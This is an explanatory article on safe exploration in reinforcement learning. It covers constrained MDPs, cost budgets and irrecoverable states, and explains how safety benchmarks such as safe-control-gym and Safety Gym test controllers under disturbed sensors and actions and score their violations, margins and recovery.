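# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: testing whether a learning controller enters unsafe states

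## What is safe exploration, and what counts as an unsafe state?

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a program learn a control task by trial and error without causing damage. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that scored well. Although a bad trial in a video game only loses points, one on a helicopter or a gas turbine can wreck the machine or injure somebody nearby. A program that starts with no knowledge of the machine cannot tell in advance which trials are dangerous.

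### A drone that moves only up and down

Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, a suite of simulated control tasks, include a drone that can only rise and sink. Its motors produce a total thrust T, and its motion follows one equation:

acceleration = T/m − g

where m is the drone's mass and g is gravity. Suppose the drone has a mass of 1 kg, the motors can deliver anything from 0 to 19.6 newtons, and gravity is 9.8 m/s². Then 9.8 newtons hold it still, full thrust accelerates it upwards at 9.8 m/s², and zero thrust lets it drop like a stone. It starts at rest 3 m above the ground, its task is to hover at 2 m, and it must not go below a minimum height of 1 m.

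The state is everything that affects what happens next, which here means the drone's height and vertical speed. The observation is what the sensors report about the state, possibly with errors. The action is the thrust that the controller commands, say twenty times a second. After each action, the controller receives a reward, a number that is higher the closer the drone is to 2 m. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns each observation into an action. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, say 200 actions or ten seconds. Learning means adjusting the policy so that the total reward per episode goes up. States, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the drone got there.

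### Why a learner has to take chances

A policy that always commands 9.8 newtons of thrust keeps the drone at 3 m and gets the same mediocre reward at every step. To find out whether less thrust would do better, the learner has to try a different command. Trying actions with uncertain effects in order to learn from them is called exploration. The usual methods are crude. Under an ε-greedy rule, the learner mostly takes the action with the best record but, with a small probability ε, takes one at random. For continuous commands such as thrust, it often adds a small random number to the policy's command.

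Neither rule accounts for danger. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that choosing actions partly at random always leaves some chance of a damaging one. A new learner that picks the drone's thrust uniformly at random commands exactly the hover thrust on average, but the errors accumulate in the speed and then in the height. After two seconds the typical drift is about 2 m, the drone's entire margin, and roughly one flight in six is below the limit at that moment. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that ε-greedy exploration can crash a helicopter repeatedly. They add that a learner exploring at random, without prior knowledge, must visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable.

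### Safe set, unsafe state, cost

An engineer usually states safety as a condition on the state. For the drone, the condition is a height of at least 1 m. The states that meet it form the safe set, and all others are unsafe. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses limits of this kind. It sets a minimum altitude for a drone flying in a vertical plane, and a track limit of 20 cm either side of the centre for a cart balancing a pole.

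A learning algorithm needs numbers, so the condition becomes a cost, which is positive when the state breaks the constraint and zero otherwise. The designer still has to choose its shape. In *CRAX* (2026), a recent benchmark, leaving a permitted region carries a flat cost, while breaking a height limit carries a cost that grows with the distance past the threshold. With a flat cost, a drone at 99 cm and a drone lying on the ground score the same. (Control engineers also use "cost" for poor tracking of the target, which is just negative reward. The safety cost is a separate number.)

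Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* for keeping the safety requirement separate from the reward, rather than subtracting a penalty from the reward, because nobody can work out the right penalty from the requirement before training. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may stop the learner from learning anything. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the same work, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the pay is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly, even after the fines. The alternative is to set an acceptable collision rate and let the algorithm raise the fine until the car meets it.

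The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) makes this exact. It is an MDP with a cost function and a cost budget d. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π over an episode, and C(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is then:

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d

"Expected" means averaged over everything random, such as gusts, starting positions and the policy's own random choices. Ray and colleagues proposed this as the standard formalism for safe exploration, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists it among the most popular of the seven formulations it compares. Many versions also discount the cost at step t by multiplying it by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 200 counts for about 13% of a crash at the start, even though the later crash is no less serious.

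### A budget does not protect every step

In this example, the drone incurs a cost of 1 for each step below 1 m, and the cost budget is 2 per episode. Here are three policies.

| Policy | Episodes with a violation | Cost of the worst episode | Expected cost | Within budget? | Never below 1 m? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settles at 2 m and stays there | none | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Dips to 95 cm for two steps in every episode | all | 2 | 2 | yes | no |
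| Settles at 2 m in 49 episodes out of 50; crashes halfway through the other and spends 100 steps on the ground | 1 in 50 | 100 | 2 | yes | no |

All three policies satisfy the CMDP's constraint, so it ranks them by reward alone. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) criticizes this approach because expected cost treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. Expected cost also depends on when the simulator ends the episode. Many simulators end it at the first violation, in which case the crash adds a cost of 1 instead of 100 and the third policy looks a hundred times safer than the table shows.

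A stricter kind of constraint must hold at every step, and only the policy that stays at 2 m satisfies it. Yuan and colleagues write their constraints this way, as inequalities on the state and action at each step of the episode.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) also shows the gap between the two kinds of constraint, using a small MDP. One action brings both reward and damage, and the policy can repeat it any number of times before stopping. If expected damage is limited to c, the optimal policy takes the damaging action with probability c/(1+c) each time. For c = 5, one episode in six has no damage and about 13% have more than ten units. If the limit of 5 must instead hold with probability one, every episode under the optimal policy has exactly five units.

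A tight budget still limits how often violations occur. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so an undiscounted budget of 0.01 keeps violations to at most one episode in a hundred. But a low probability of violation doesn't guarantee a low expected cost. The crashing policy violates the limit in only 2% of episodes and still has an expected cost of 2. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats a cumulative-cost constraint and a constraint on the probability of staying in a safe set as related but not equivalent. The difference disappears when the budget is zero, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are practically always zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the thresholds of the methods it compares to 0 for this reason.

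Another weakness is that the budget limits only the expected cost calculated from the start of the episode. When the third policy begins its fall, the expected cost still to come is about 100, but the policy still satisfies the CMDP's constraint. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) fixes this by limiting the expected future cost after every history that the policy can produce. A limit of 2 rules out the crashing policy and still permits the small dips.

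### States that are safe but already lost

Suppose the exploring learner commands zero thrust for half a second, starting from rest at 3 m. The drone is then at about 1.78 m and falling at 4.9 m/s. It is still 78 cm inside the safe set, and its cost so far is zero. But a drone falling at speed v, with a greatest upward acceleration a, needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which here is 1.23 m. Even full thrust will not prevent the violation now. It would have had to start no later than about 0.45 seconds into the drop, at a height of 2 m.

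In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. They give the example of a car that is too close to a pedestrian, and moving too fast, for braking to help. They count irrecoverable states as unsafe. In a narrower usage, only states that break the stated constraint are unsafe, and irrecoverable states are a separate hazard within the safe set. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) describes the existence of irrecoverable states as a major challenge for safe reinforcement learning.

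The reward can be misleading in these states. Hans and colleagues simulated a gas turbine in which more fuel gives more power but also strengthens a "humming" in the combustion chamber that can destroy the machine. In their equations, each step multiplies the humming by twice the fuel level, and the controller can cut fuel by only 0.05 per step. If the turbine starts at a fuel level of 0.95 with humming at 0.5, the reward is almost the highest the formula allows, but the humming crosses the damage threshold on the seventh step even if the controller cuts fuel at every step.

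In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) identify unrecoverable states by working backwards from the end of the episode. An action is safe if its own average cost is within the threshold and every state it might lead to is safe. A state is safe if it has at least one safe action. Applying these definitions back to the start excludes unrecoverable states as well as openly unsafe ones. However, the calculation requires knowledge of the dynamics, meaning how actions change the state, which the learner doesn't have yet. Thomas and colleagues ask the engineer to list only violations, because listing unrecoverable states would also require this knowledge.

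In practice, whether a state counts as safe also depends on whether a backup policy can recover the system from it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) illustrates this with two trajectories that both start inside the stated limits. The backup policy steers one back to a region where it can keep the system, but the other crosses the limit. A weaker backup policy can recover the system from fewer of the states inside the limits.

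### During learning and afterwards

A learning controller can be tested for whether it enters unsafe states during training and whether its finished policy enters them afterward. A controller can pass either test and fail the other. For example, a learner may crash a simulated drone ten thousand times and still produce a policy that hovers without error. In another case, a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and changes it if it would lead to an unsafe state, may keep the drone above 1 m throughout training, but the policy may fly the drone into the ground as soon as it runs without the filter.

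The CMDP mostly concerns the finished policy. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that it defines which policies are acceptable without describing how to satisfy the constraints during training. They note that violations in a simulator are usually harmless, but expect that problems which are hard to simulate, especially those involving people, will lead to training in the real world. Researchers differ on how strictly to limit violations during learning. Zuo and colleagues allow violations but bound their running total, and steps that stay under the threshold do not offset those that exceed it. They contrast this with earlier work that allows no violations but needs a known safe region to start from.

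The word "noise" can also mean two different things. García and Fernández add small Gaussian noise to an existing controller's actions to discover better ones. Without noise, the helicopter never crashes but never improves, while more noise helps it find better actions but increases the risk. The learner adds this exploration noise itself, can record the action it actually tried, and can stop adding noise when learning ends. Yuan and colleagues' suite can also inject noise into the commands or sensor readings to mimic the imperfections of a real robot. The tester adds this test noise, during training or afterwards, and the learner observes only its effects. Both kinds can move a drone in the same way, but the learner has direct access only to the noise it added itself.

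### Where the problem came from

In early work on industrial control, Hans and colleagues at Siemens proposed two components for using reinforcement learning safely on production plants. One is a learned function that estimates how safe an action is, and the other is a backup policy that leads the system back to known, safe states. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, instead called a policy safe at level δ if, whenever someone calls off the exploration, the system can return to its starting state with probability at least δ. They also argued that a list of safe states isn't always enough. In their example, two policies take the same action in the same state, but one is safe at level 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a trap because it keeps repeating a risky action. Ray and colleagues reject the ability to return as a general definition of safety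 because it forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the problem to a wider audience as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its running example is a cleaning robot, which should experiment with mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Amodei and colleagues grant that engineers can often prevent such accidents with a hard-coded rule, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it is too close to the ground. This works when there are few possible failures and the designers know all of them, which Amodei and colleagues thought unlikely for a system running a power grid.

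"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes six approaches to safe exploration. A learner can optimise for the worst case, or for low variance, instead of the average. It can start from expert demonstrations, which reduces how much it needs to explore. It can explore in simulation. It can explore freely within a region where even the worst action is survivable, as a quadcopter can when it is high enough for someone to rescue it. It can limit itself to actions from which a trusted policy could recover; a dive, for example, is acceptable if the trusted policy could still pull out. Or it can ask a human before doing anything risky, though it may need to ask too often or too fast for people to keep up.

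Amodei and colleagues also asked for a broad suite of test environments with pitfalls that a careful learner could foresee, covering both physical and abstract catastrophes. Safety Gym, released three years later, partly meets that request. It has 18 benchmark environments in which simulated robots cross cluttered spaces and reward and cost are separate signals, but it covers only physical catastrophes.

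## How is a learning controller tested with disturbed inputs and noisy sensors?

Testers usually check whether a controller stays safe under realistic conditions by running it in a simulator, adding errors to its sensor readings or commands, and counting how often the system breaks its constraint. The errors represent the effects of worn motors, wind and cheap sensors. The tester has to decide where to add the errors, how they vary over time, how large they are, and whether the controller is still learning while they are present.

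### One control step

Before an episode starts, the simulator sets the initial state x₀ and the physical parameters p. For the drone that only rises and sinks, p is just the mass. The simulator then repeats the same loop at every step t:

1. The sensors report x̃ₜ = xₜ + eₜ, where xₜ is the true state and eₜ is the observation perturbation.
2. The policy π chooses an action from that report: uₜ = π(x̃ₜ).
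3. The motors deliver ũₜ = uₜ + dₜ, where dₜ is the action disturbance.
4. The physics produces the next state, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, ũₜ, wₜ; p), where wₜ is any outside force, such as wind.

A tester can therefore vary x₀, p, e, d and w. The safe-control-gym suite by Yuan and colleagues has settings for all five.

An action disturbance moves the drone directly, while a sensor error does harm only by leading the policy to choose a wrong action. Whether the drone is in an unsafe state depends on its true state xₜ, not on the sensor readings.

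For the one-dimensional drone, outside forces and action disturbances are interchangeable, because a downward gust of 1 newton and a thrust shortfall of 1 newton have the same effect on its acceleration. They are no longer interchangeable in systems with more ways to move. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, Glossop (2022) tested controllers on the suite's cart-pole, a cart on a track with a pole hinged on top. The action disturbance pushes the cart sideways, as its motor does, but the outside force taps the top of the pole, where the motor cannot push.

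Many faults cannot be described as a number added to the signal. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of over sixty test tasks, therefore uses a more general function for sensor disturbances, x̃ₜ = D(xₜ), and a similar one for actions. The Real-World RL suite, introduced in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), includes several such faults. A sensor can stick at its last value or drop out and report zero. An action can arrive n steps late, so that ũₜ = uₜ₋ₙ, or repeat for several steps. Whether a fault is dangerous depends on the constraint. For example, a drone whose height sensor reports zero will climb, which is harmless near a floor but dangerous near a ceiling.

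Gu and colleagues also disturb the reward or cost that the learner receives. These disturbances only matter while the controller is learning, because a finished policy does not use the reward or the cost.

If the controller includes a safety filter or a recovery policy, what a test measures also depends on whether the noise is added before or after that component. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to the proposed action before it reaches the filter, which tests whether the filter corrects bad proposals. *SafeExplorer* (2026) adds noise to every action, including those of the recovery policy, which tests whether the system stays safe when the motors do not carry out the correction exactly. A filter could pass the first test and fail the second, even though both could be described as "action noise".

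### White noise, steps and impulses

Three shapes are common, and safe-control-gym has all of them for both actions and observations. With A for the size and t₀ for the starting step, they are:

- White noise: dₜ is a fresh random number at every step, independent of the others, usually Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
- Step: dₜ = 0 before t₀, and dₜ = A from then on.
- Impulse: dₜ = A for a limited number of steps after t₀, and 0 otherwise.

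The same formulas apply to the sensor error eₜ. White noise resembles electrical noise in a sensor, a step resembles a badly calibrated sensor or a motor that has lost some power, and an impulse resembles a knock.

Researchers use these names inconsistently. Glossop's impulse lasts two steps. *Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses an "impulse" on safe-control-gym tasks, but it starts at step 20, stays at full size until step 100, and then shrinks by 10% per step, which is closer to a temporary step disturbance. A controller that survives a two-step impulse may well fail an eighty-step one of the same size, so a test report needs to give the duration as well as the name.

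Glossop also tried sawtooth and triangle waves, which repeat throughout the episode. These waves do not always average zero. For example, a sawtooth that climbs from 0 to A and drops back averages A/2, so it combines a fluctuation with a constant error.

The size of the noise also needs to be chosen carefully, because the components of a state have different units. The cart-pole's state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. A standard deviation of 0.15 on every component means an error of 15 cm in position and almost 9 degrees in angle. The position error is large on a track with limits at 20 cm either side.

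### How safe-control-gym works

Yuan and colleagues built their suite so that control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers could test their methods on the same problems. It simulates three unstable systems: the one-dimensional drone, the cart-pole, and a drone that flies in a vertical plane.

In the cart-pole, the action is a force F on the cart. For small angles and slow rotation, the equation that Yuan and colleagues use for the pole reduces to:

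angular acceleration ≈ (gθ − F/M) / (l · (4/3 − mₚ/M))

Here θ is the pole's angle from vertical, l is half its length, mₚ is its mass, and M is the mass of cart and pole together. The term gθ makes the system unstable, because the further the pole leans, the faster it falls. An action disturbance replaces F with F + d, whereas a parameter change alters the dynamics. For example, doubling the pole's length without changing the masses slows its fall by a factor of about 1.4, so a policy trained on the short pole has the wrong timing.

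The two-dimensional drone has two motor pairs with thrusts T₁ and T₂:

- sideways acceleration = sin θ · (T₁ + T₂)/m
- upward acceleration = cos θ · (T₁ + T₂)/m − g
- angular acceleration = (T₂ − T₁) · r/I

where θ is now the drone's tilt, r is the leverage of the motors and I is the drone's resistance to turning. An equal error on both thrusts makes a level drone rise or sink. An error on only one also tilts it, and then the drone slides sideways and loses lift. A tester who disturbs both motors equally will never see that failure.

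The suite's two kinds of task are stabilisation, where the system has to stay at a fixed point, and tracking, where it has to follow a path such as a circle or a figure of eight. Yuan and colleagues also ran one tracking task that they deliberately made impossible by setting constraints narrower than the path, so a controller had to leave the path to respect them.

The suite writes every constraint in the same form:

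c(xᵢ, uᵢ) ≤ 0 at every step i of the episode

A minimum height of 0.9 m is written as the constraint c = 0.9 − z, where z is the drone's height. At 1.0 m, c is −0.1, so the drone has 10 cm to spare, and at 0.85 m, c is +0.05, which is a violation. A track limit of 20 cm either side needs two constraints, one for each end. Constraints can also apply to the action, for example to cap the thrust, and users can add their own. The simulator evaluates every constraint at each step and returns the results with the observation.

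The tester specifies probability distributions for the initial state and the physical parameters, and the simulator draws new values from them. These settings, the constraints and the task all go into a configuration file, so another laboratory can repeat the test with an identical setup. Yuan and colleagues' simulator ran 10 to 20 times faster than real time on an ordinary laptop processor. At the slower speed, two thousand ten-second flights would take about half an hour, so it is practical to test many disturbance sizes.

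The suite can also give the controller the system's equations, which many classical controllers need but most reinforcement learning methods don't use. This makes it possible to test a controller with a wrong model of the system. Yuan and colleagues gave some controllers a model whose parameters were 150% too high, without changing the simulated system itself, as randomising its parameters would.

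Researchers still use the suite. For example, *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* runs stabilisation and tracking tasks on the cart-pole and the two-dimensional drone.

### Disturbances during learning, and afterwards

The Real-World RL suite is less specialised in safety but covers more complicated bodies, up to a simulated humanoid with 21 motor commands. Its constraints are true-or-false conditions. One limits how fast the cart-pole's pole may turn, but only when the pole is close to upright. A single coefficient between 0 and 1 tightens or loosens all the limits. The suite can also change physical parameters from one episode to the next on a schedule. In the cyclic schedule, a parameter drifts up to a maximum and then resets, as when a machine wears out and somebody replaces it.

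In one set of experiments with the suite, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained policies on undisturbed systems and then changed a parameter such as the pole's length. In another, they varied the length from episode to episode during training, between 0.9 and 1.1 in the easiest version and between 0.3 and 3.0 in the hardest (the normal value is 1.0). In most of their experiments, they measured the policy while it was learning, with no separate evaluation phase, reasoning that a real system usually has no separate copy to practise on.

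Gu and colleagues call a test post-training if disturbances act only during testing, on a policy trained without them, and in-training if disturbances act during both training and testing. In their tests, the disturbances can be random, come from an adversary that tries to do harm, or be changes to the robot or its surroundings. They can act at every step, once per episode or at intervals.

An in-training score of this kind is hard to interpret by itself. If the score is poor, the noise may have prevented the controller from learning, or the controller may have learned well and be struggling with the noise during the test. To separate the two, a tester can train with and without disturbances and test each resulting policy both ways:

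| | Tested without disturbances | Tested with disturbances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained without disturbances | undisturbed control | post-training test |
| Trained with disturbances | effect of the noise on what the policy learned | in-training test, as Gu and colleagues define it |

Glossop ran a finer version of this grid, with several noise levels in training and several in testing.

All four cells describe the finished policy. To find out whether the learner was safe while it was learning, the tester also has to count violations during training.

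### A test protocol

These studies suggest the following procedure for testing a controller.

1. State the constraint as c(x, u) ≤ 0, with units, and apply it to the true state.

2. Choose the channel, shape and size of the disturbance, including its duration. If there is a safety filter, record whether the disturbance enters before or after it. It makes sense to start with one channel at a time, because that shows which one caused a failure, and then to combine them. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues picked mild settings at which their learners still came close to normal performance on each disturbance alone. When they applied them all together during training, the reward on the cart-pole fell from about 860 to below 490.

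3. Decide whether the disturbances act during training, during testing or both.

4. Fix the seeds. A seed is the number that determines a run's random choices, so the same seed gives the same sequence of noise. Training seeds and test seeds answer different questions. Several training runs, such as the ten seeds in *SafeExplorer* or the five that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues used, show how much the result depends on luck in learning. Repeated test episodes show only how one finished policy behaves. Using the same test seeds for every controller is also worthwhile, because each controller then faces the same noise.

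5. Run the undisturbed control first. One of Glossop's five controllers had an added layer that was supposed to correct unsafe actions, and it performed poorly even without disturbances. She had set limits on both the cart's position and the pole's angle, and the layer could handle only one limit at a time. Without the control run, that failure could have looked like sensitivity to noise.

6. Sweep the size from zero up to the point where the controllers fail. Glossop adjusted her ranges by hand to achieve this. For steps and impulses the sweep should include both signs, since an error that pushes the drone upwards says little about the floor. For white noise with mean zero, the sign makes no difference. Wan and colleagues multiply a standard Gaussian by a factor from −1 to 1 in increments of 0.1, so the negative half of their sweep repeats the positive half.

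7. Log the true state, the sensed state, the commanded action and the delivered action at every step, and count violations from the true state. The length of each episode matters as well. Glossop reports that one algorithm's average reward looked relatively good under large disturbances because it failed quickly, leaving fewer steps in the average.

*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* uses 100 independent test episodes per setting, while Glossop used 25, all from the same starting state. If the starting state is fixed, the disturbance is a step and the policy is deterministic, every episode is identical, so 25 episodes provide no more information than one. In that case the tester should vary the starting state.

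### A constant error against a random one

This example shows why the shape of an error can matter more than its size. The drone has a mass of 1 kg, as before, but now it hovers at 1.0 m and must not go below 0.9 m. Instead of a neural network it uses a proportional-derivative controller, a standard formula that corrects the height in proportion to the error and brakes in proportion to the speed. Nothing is learning, so this is a post-training test. With both gains set to 4, the commanded thrust in newtons is:

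T = 9.8 + 4 · (1.0 − z̃) − 4v

where z̃ is the sensed height and v is the vertical speed. Gravity cancels the 9.8, which leaves an acceleration of 4(1.0 − z̃) − 4v. The controller takes a new reading every 0.02 seconds.

In the first case, the height sensor always reads 0.15 m too high, so z̃ = z + 0.15. Once the drone has settled, its speed and acceleration are zero, so the equation gives z̃ = 1.0 and therefore z = 0.85 m. The drone stays at this height, 5 cm below the limit. If the error appears suddenly during a steady hover, the drone sinks past 0.9 m after about 1.1 seconds, and around 440 of the 500 steps in a ten-second flight are violations.

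Now suppose that the sensor has no constant error, but each reading contains an independent Gaussian error e with a standard deviation of σ = 0.15 m. The typical error is as large as before. Write y = z − 1.0 for the drone's true distance from its target. Its acceleration is:

−4y − 4v − 4e

Each error acts for 0.02 seconds and changes the speed by −4e × 0.02. These small kicks are independent, so their variances add up. There are 50 of them per second, and together they add variance to the speed at a rate of:

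q = 50 × (4 × 0.15 × 0.02)² = 0.0072 per second

Treating the kicks as continuous white noise, the averages of y², yv and v² eventually stop changing, which gives three equations:

- The average of y² is constant, so the average of yv is zero.
- The average of yv is constant, so the average of v² is 4 times the average of y².
- The average of v² is constant, so 8 times the average of v² equals q.

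The average of v² is therefore 0.0009 and the average of y² is 0.000225, so the drone's true height has a standard deviation of 0.015 m, a tenth of the sensor's error. (A calculation with discrete steps of 0.02 seconds instead of continuous noise gives 0.0151 m.) The limit is more than six standard deviations away, and the drone would cross it in roughly one ten-second flight in a billion.

The drone responds over about half a second and receives about 25 readings in that time. Errors in opposite directions therefore largely cancel before they can move the drone, but a constant error doesn't cancel at all.

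The example also shows what goes wrong if the tester counts violations from the sensor readings:

| Sensor error | True height after settling | Sensed height | Violations in the true heights | Violations in the sensed heights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant, +0.15 m | 0.85 m | 1.00 m | every step | none |
| Independent, standard deviation 0.15 m | 1.00 m, varying by 0.015 m | 1.00 m, varying by 0.15 m | practically none | about a quarter of steps |

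The sensed heights give the wrong answer in both cases. They make the unsafe drone look perfect and the safe one look dangerous.

The result for random noise depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the controller reads the speed exactly. If it had to estimate the speed by subtracting successive noisy heights, the estimate would have an error of about 10 m/s, which the gain of 4 would turn into thrust errors of about 40 newtons. The motors can deliver only 0 to 19.6 newtons, so the calculation above would no longer apply.

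The other assumption is that the errors are independent and change quickly compared with the drone's response. With these gains, the standard deviation of the height is σ times the square root of half the duration of each error in seconds. If each error lasted 0.2 seconds instead of 0.02, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 cm, and the limit would be only about two standard deviations away. A noise test with σ = 0.15 m is therefore much harder at five readings a second than at fifty, so a published σ is hard to interpret without the time step.

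Duration also matters for action disturbances. If the motors permanently deliver 0.6 newtons less than commanded, about 6% of the hover thrust, the drone settles at 0.85 m, just as it did with the constant sensor error. If they fail completely for only two steps, it dips to about 0.92 m and then returns to 1.0 m. Engineers often correct a permanent shortfall by adding an integral term, which keeps raising the thrust until the height error is gone. This would compensate for the weak motors but not the faulty sensor, because the controller would still hold the sensed height, rather than the true height, at 1.0 m.

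## Which safety properties does such a test measure?

A test log contains the true state at every step, and testers can compute several safety measures from it. In the formulas below, Iₜ is 1 if the true state at step t is unsafe and 0 if it is safe.

### Violations while learning

The simplest measure is a count:

V = sum of Iₜ over all training steps

The best value of V is zero. A high value means that learning did damage, or would have done so on a real machine. Dividing V by the number of training steps N gives the cost rate, ρ = V/N. If a drone trains for a million steps and is unsafe in 20,000 of them, its cost rate is 0.02, or an average of 4 unsafe steps per 200-step episode. This average exceeds a cost budget of 2 per episode.

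Testers also have to decide what counts as one violation. A crash that leaves the drone on the ground for 100 steps is 100 unsafe steps but only one entry into an unsafe state. By default, Safety Gym counts unsafe steps, while several earlier studies that Ray and colleagues cite counted entries. Counting entries is better if the impact does the damage, and counting steps is better if the damage grows with time, as in an overheating motor.

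### The safety of the finished policy

For a finished policy, the tester averages the total cost per episode over many test episodes. The policy satisfies the constraint if this average, C, is no more than the budget, d. Some researchers report the ratio C/d to compare tasks with different budgets. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to Safety Gym, lists one algorithm with an average cost of 37.62 on a navigation task with a budget of 25, which is a ratio of 1.50, or 50% over budget.

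Ray and colleagues use a different scale:

normalised violation = max(0, C − d) / (C₀ − d)

where C₀ is the cost of an algorithm that ignores the constraint. A value of 1 means that the policy is as far over budget as that algorithm, and every policy within the budget scores 0. They argue that a safety requirement usually has a point beyond which reducing the cost further doesn't make the system meaningfully safer.

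The share of time in violation is the number of unsafe steps in the test divided by the total number of steps. Policies with the same share can violate the limit in very different patterns. The dipping and crashing drone policies from the first section are both unsafe 1% of the time, but the dipping policy violates the limit in every episode and the crashing policy in only one out of 50. A tester should therefore also report the share of episodes with a violation.

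### The margin

The margin is the smallest disturbance that causes a violation:

margin = the smallest size ε at which some disturbance of that size makes the state unsafe at some step

A large margin is good. A margin near zero means that almost any error is enough to cause a violation.

The drone with the proportional-derivative controller hovers at 1.0 m and must not drop below 0.9 m. A height sensor that reads b metres too high makes it settle b metres too low, so its margin against that error is 0.10 m. A permanent thrust shortfall of F newtons lowers it by F/4 metres, so its margin against a shortfall is 0.4 newtons, about 4% of the hover thrust. A tester therefore has to report a margin together with the unit, channel, shape and sign of the disturbance. For Gaussian noise, which has no largest value, the tester has to choose an acceptable probability of violation and find the standard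 deviation at which the drone exceeds it.

Finding a violation with a sensor error of size ε proves that the margin is at most ε. Finding none does not prove that the margin is larger, because a different error of the same size might have caused one. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) plotted the cost of trained policies against the size of the sensor error. The size at which the cost passes the budget is an estimate of the margin. The cost usually rose with the size of the error, but one kind of error was an exception. It made the robots perform their task so badly that it may have kept them away from danger. Testing only the largest size can therefore miss violations at smaller ones.

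### Recovery

Some disturbances will exceed the margin, and then it matters whether the system returns to safety and how long that takes. If the disturbance ends at step t₁:

recovery time = the smallest k such that the state is safe at every step from t₁ + k onwards

A value of zero means the system was already safe when the disturbance ended and stayed safe. The condition has to cover every later step, because otherwise a drone that bobs up and down across its limit would count as recovered the first time it came back up.

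Suppose a sensor error of 0.15 m has brought the hovering drone down to 0.85 m, and then the error disappears. The drone's distance below its target after t seconds is:

0.15 · (1 + 2t) · e^(−2t)

This falls to 0.10 m after about 0.6 seconds, or 30 control steps, and the drone is then back above its limit. If the error never disappears, the drone stays below its limit. An average recovery time leaves out the episodes without a recovery, so the tester should also report how many episodes recovered. The simulator has to keep running after a violation so that the tester can measure the recovery time.

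The repeatable disturbances in the suite by Yuan and colleagues are suitable for measuring both margin and recovery time. The main scores of Safety Gym and the later benchmarks below do not include either measurement.

### Safety Gym's three measures

Ray and colleagues recommend three measures for Safety Gym: the final policy's average reward per episode, its average cost per episode, and the cost rate over the whole of training.

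The first two measures can be identical for a learner that crashed ten times during training and one that crashed ten thousand times. When Safety Gym appeared in 2019, researchers had no agreed way to compare learners' safety during training. Some looked at plots of cost over training and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes, while others counted entries into unsafe states. Ray and colleagues wanted a number that covers everything the learner did, not just its behaviour in separate test episodes.

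They concede that choosing a rate over a total is potentially controversial. A rate allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, but it can make early unsafe behavior look minor in a long run. For example, 1,000 unsafe steps give a rate of 0.01 over 100,000 steps but only 0.001 over a million. They also count all costs, not just those above the budget, because equal sums of cost typically mean equal risk.

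The final cost and the cost rate can give quite different impressions. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, one algorithm's normalised violation at the end was 0.026, but its cost rate was still about a quarter of the unconstrained learner's. (Part of the gap arises because the rate includes costs within the budget.)

A cost rate can also hide instability because it averages over training. Suppose the limit is 25 per episode, and one learner has a cost of 20 in every training episode while another alternates between 0 and 40. Their cost rates are the same, but the second learner exceeds the limit in half its episodes. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, part of the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, distinguishes such learners by measuring the largest violation during training and how often the cost stays below the limit. Its plots leave out data points beyond three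 standard deviations, though, so they may omit the episodes that determine the largest violation.

Ray and colleagues rank every learner whose final policy exceeds the budget below every learner whose final policy stays within it. When two learners are both within the budget after the same amount of training, one ranks higher if it is better on reward or cost rate and no worse on the other. If one has the higher reward and the other the lower cost rate, the rule does not rank them.

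### What later benchmarks record

Gronauer (2022) deliberately left the third measure out of *Bullet-Safety-Gym*. The scores cover only the finished policy, with its exploration noise switched off. Gronauer argues that this is valid when a learner trains in a simulator before moving to a real robot, because the policy only has to be safe on the robot. Gronauer still plots the cost during training, so readers can see the spikes, but they don't affect the scores.

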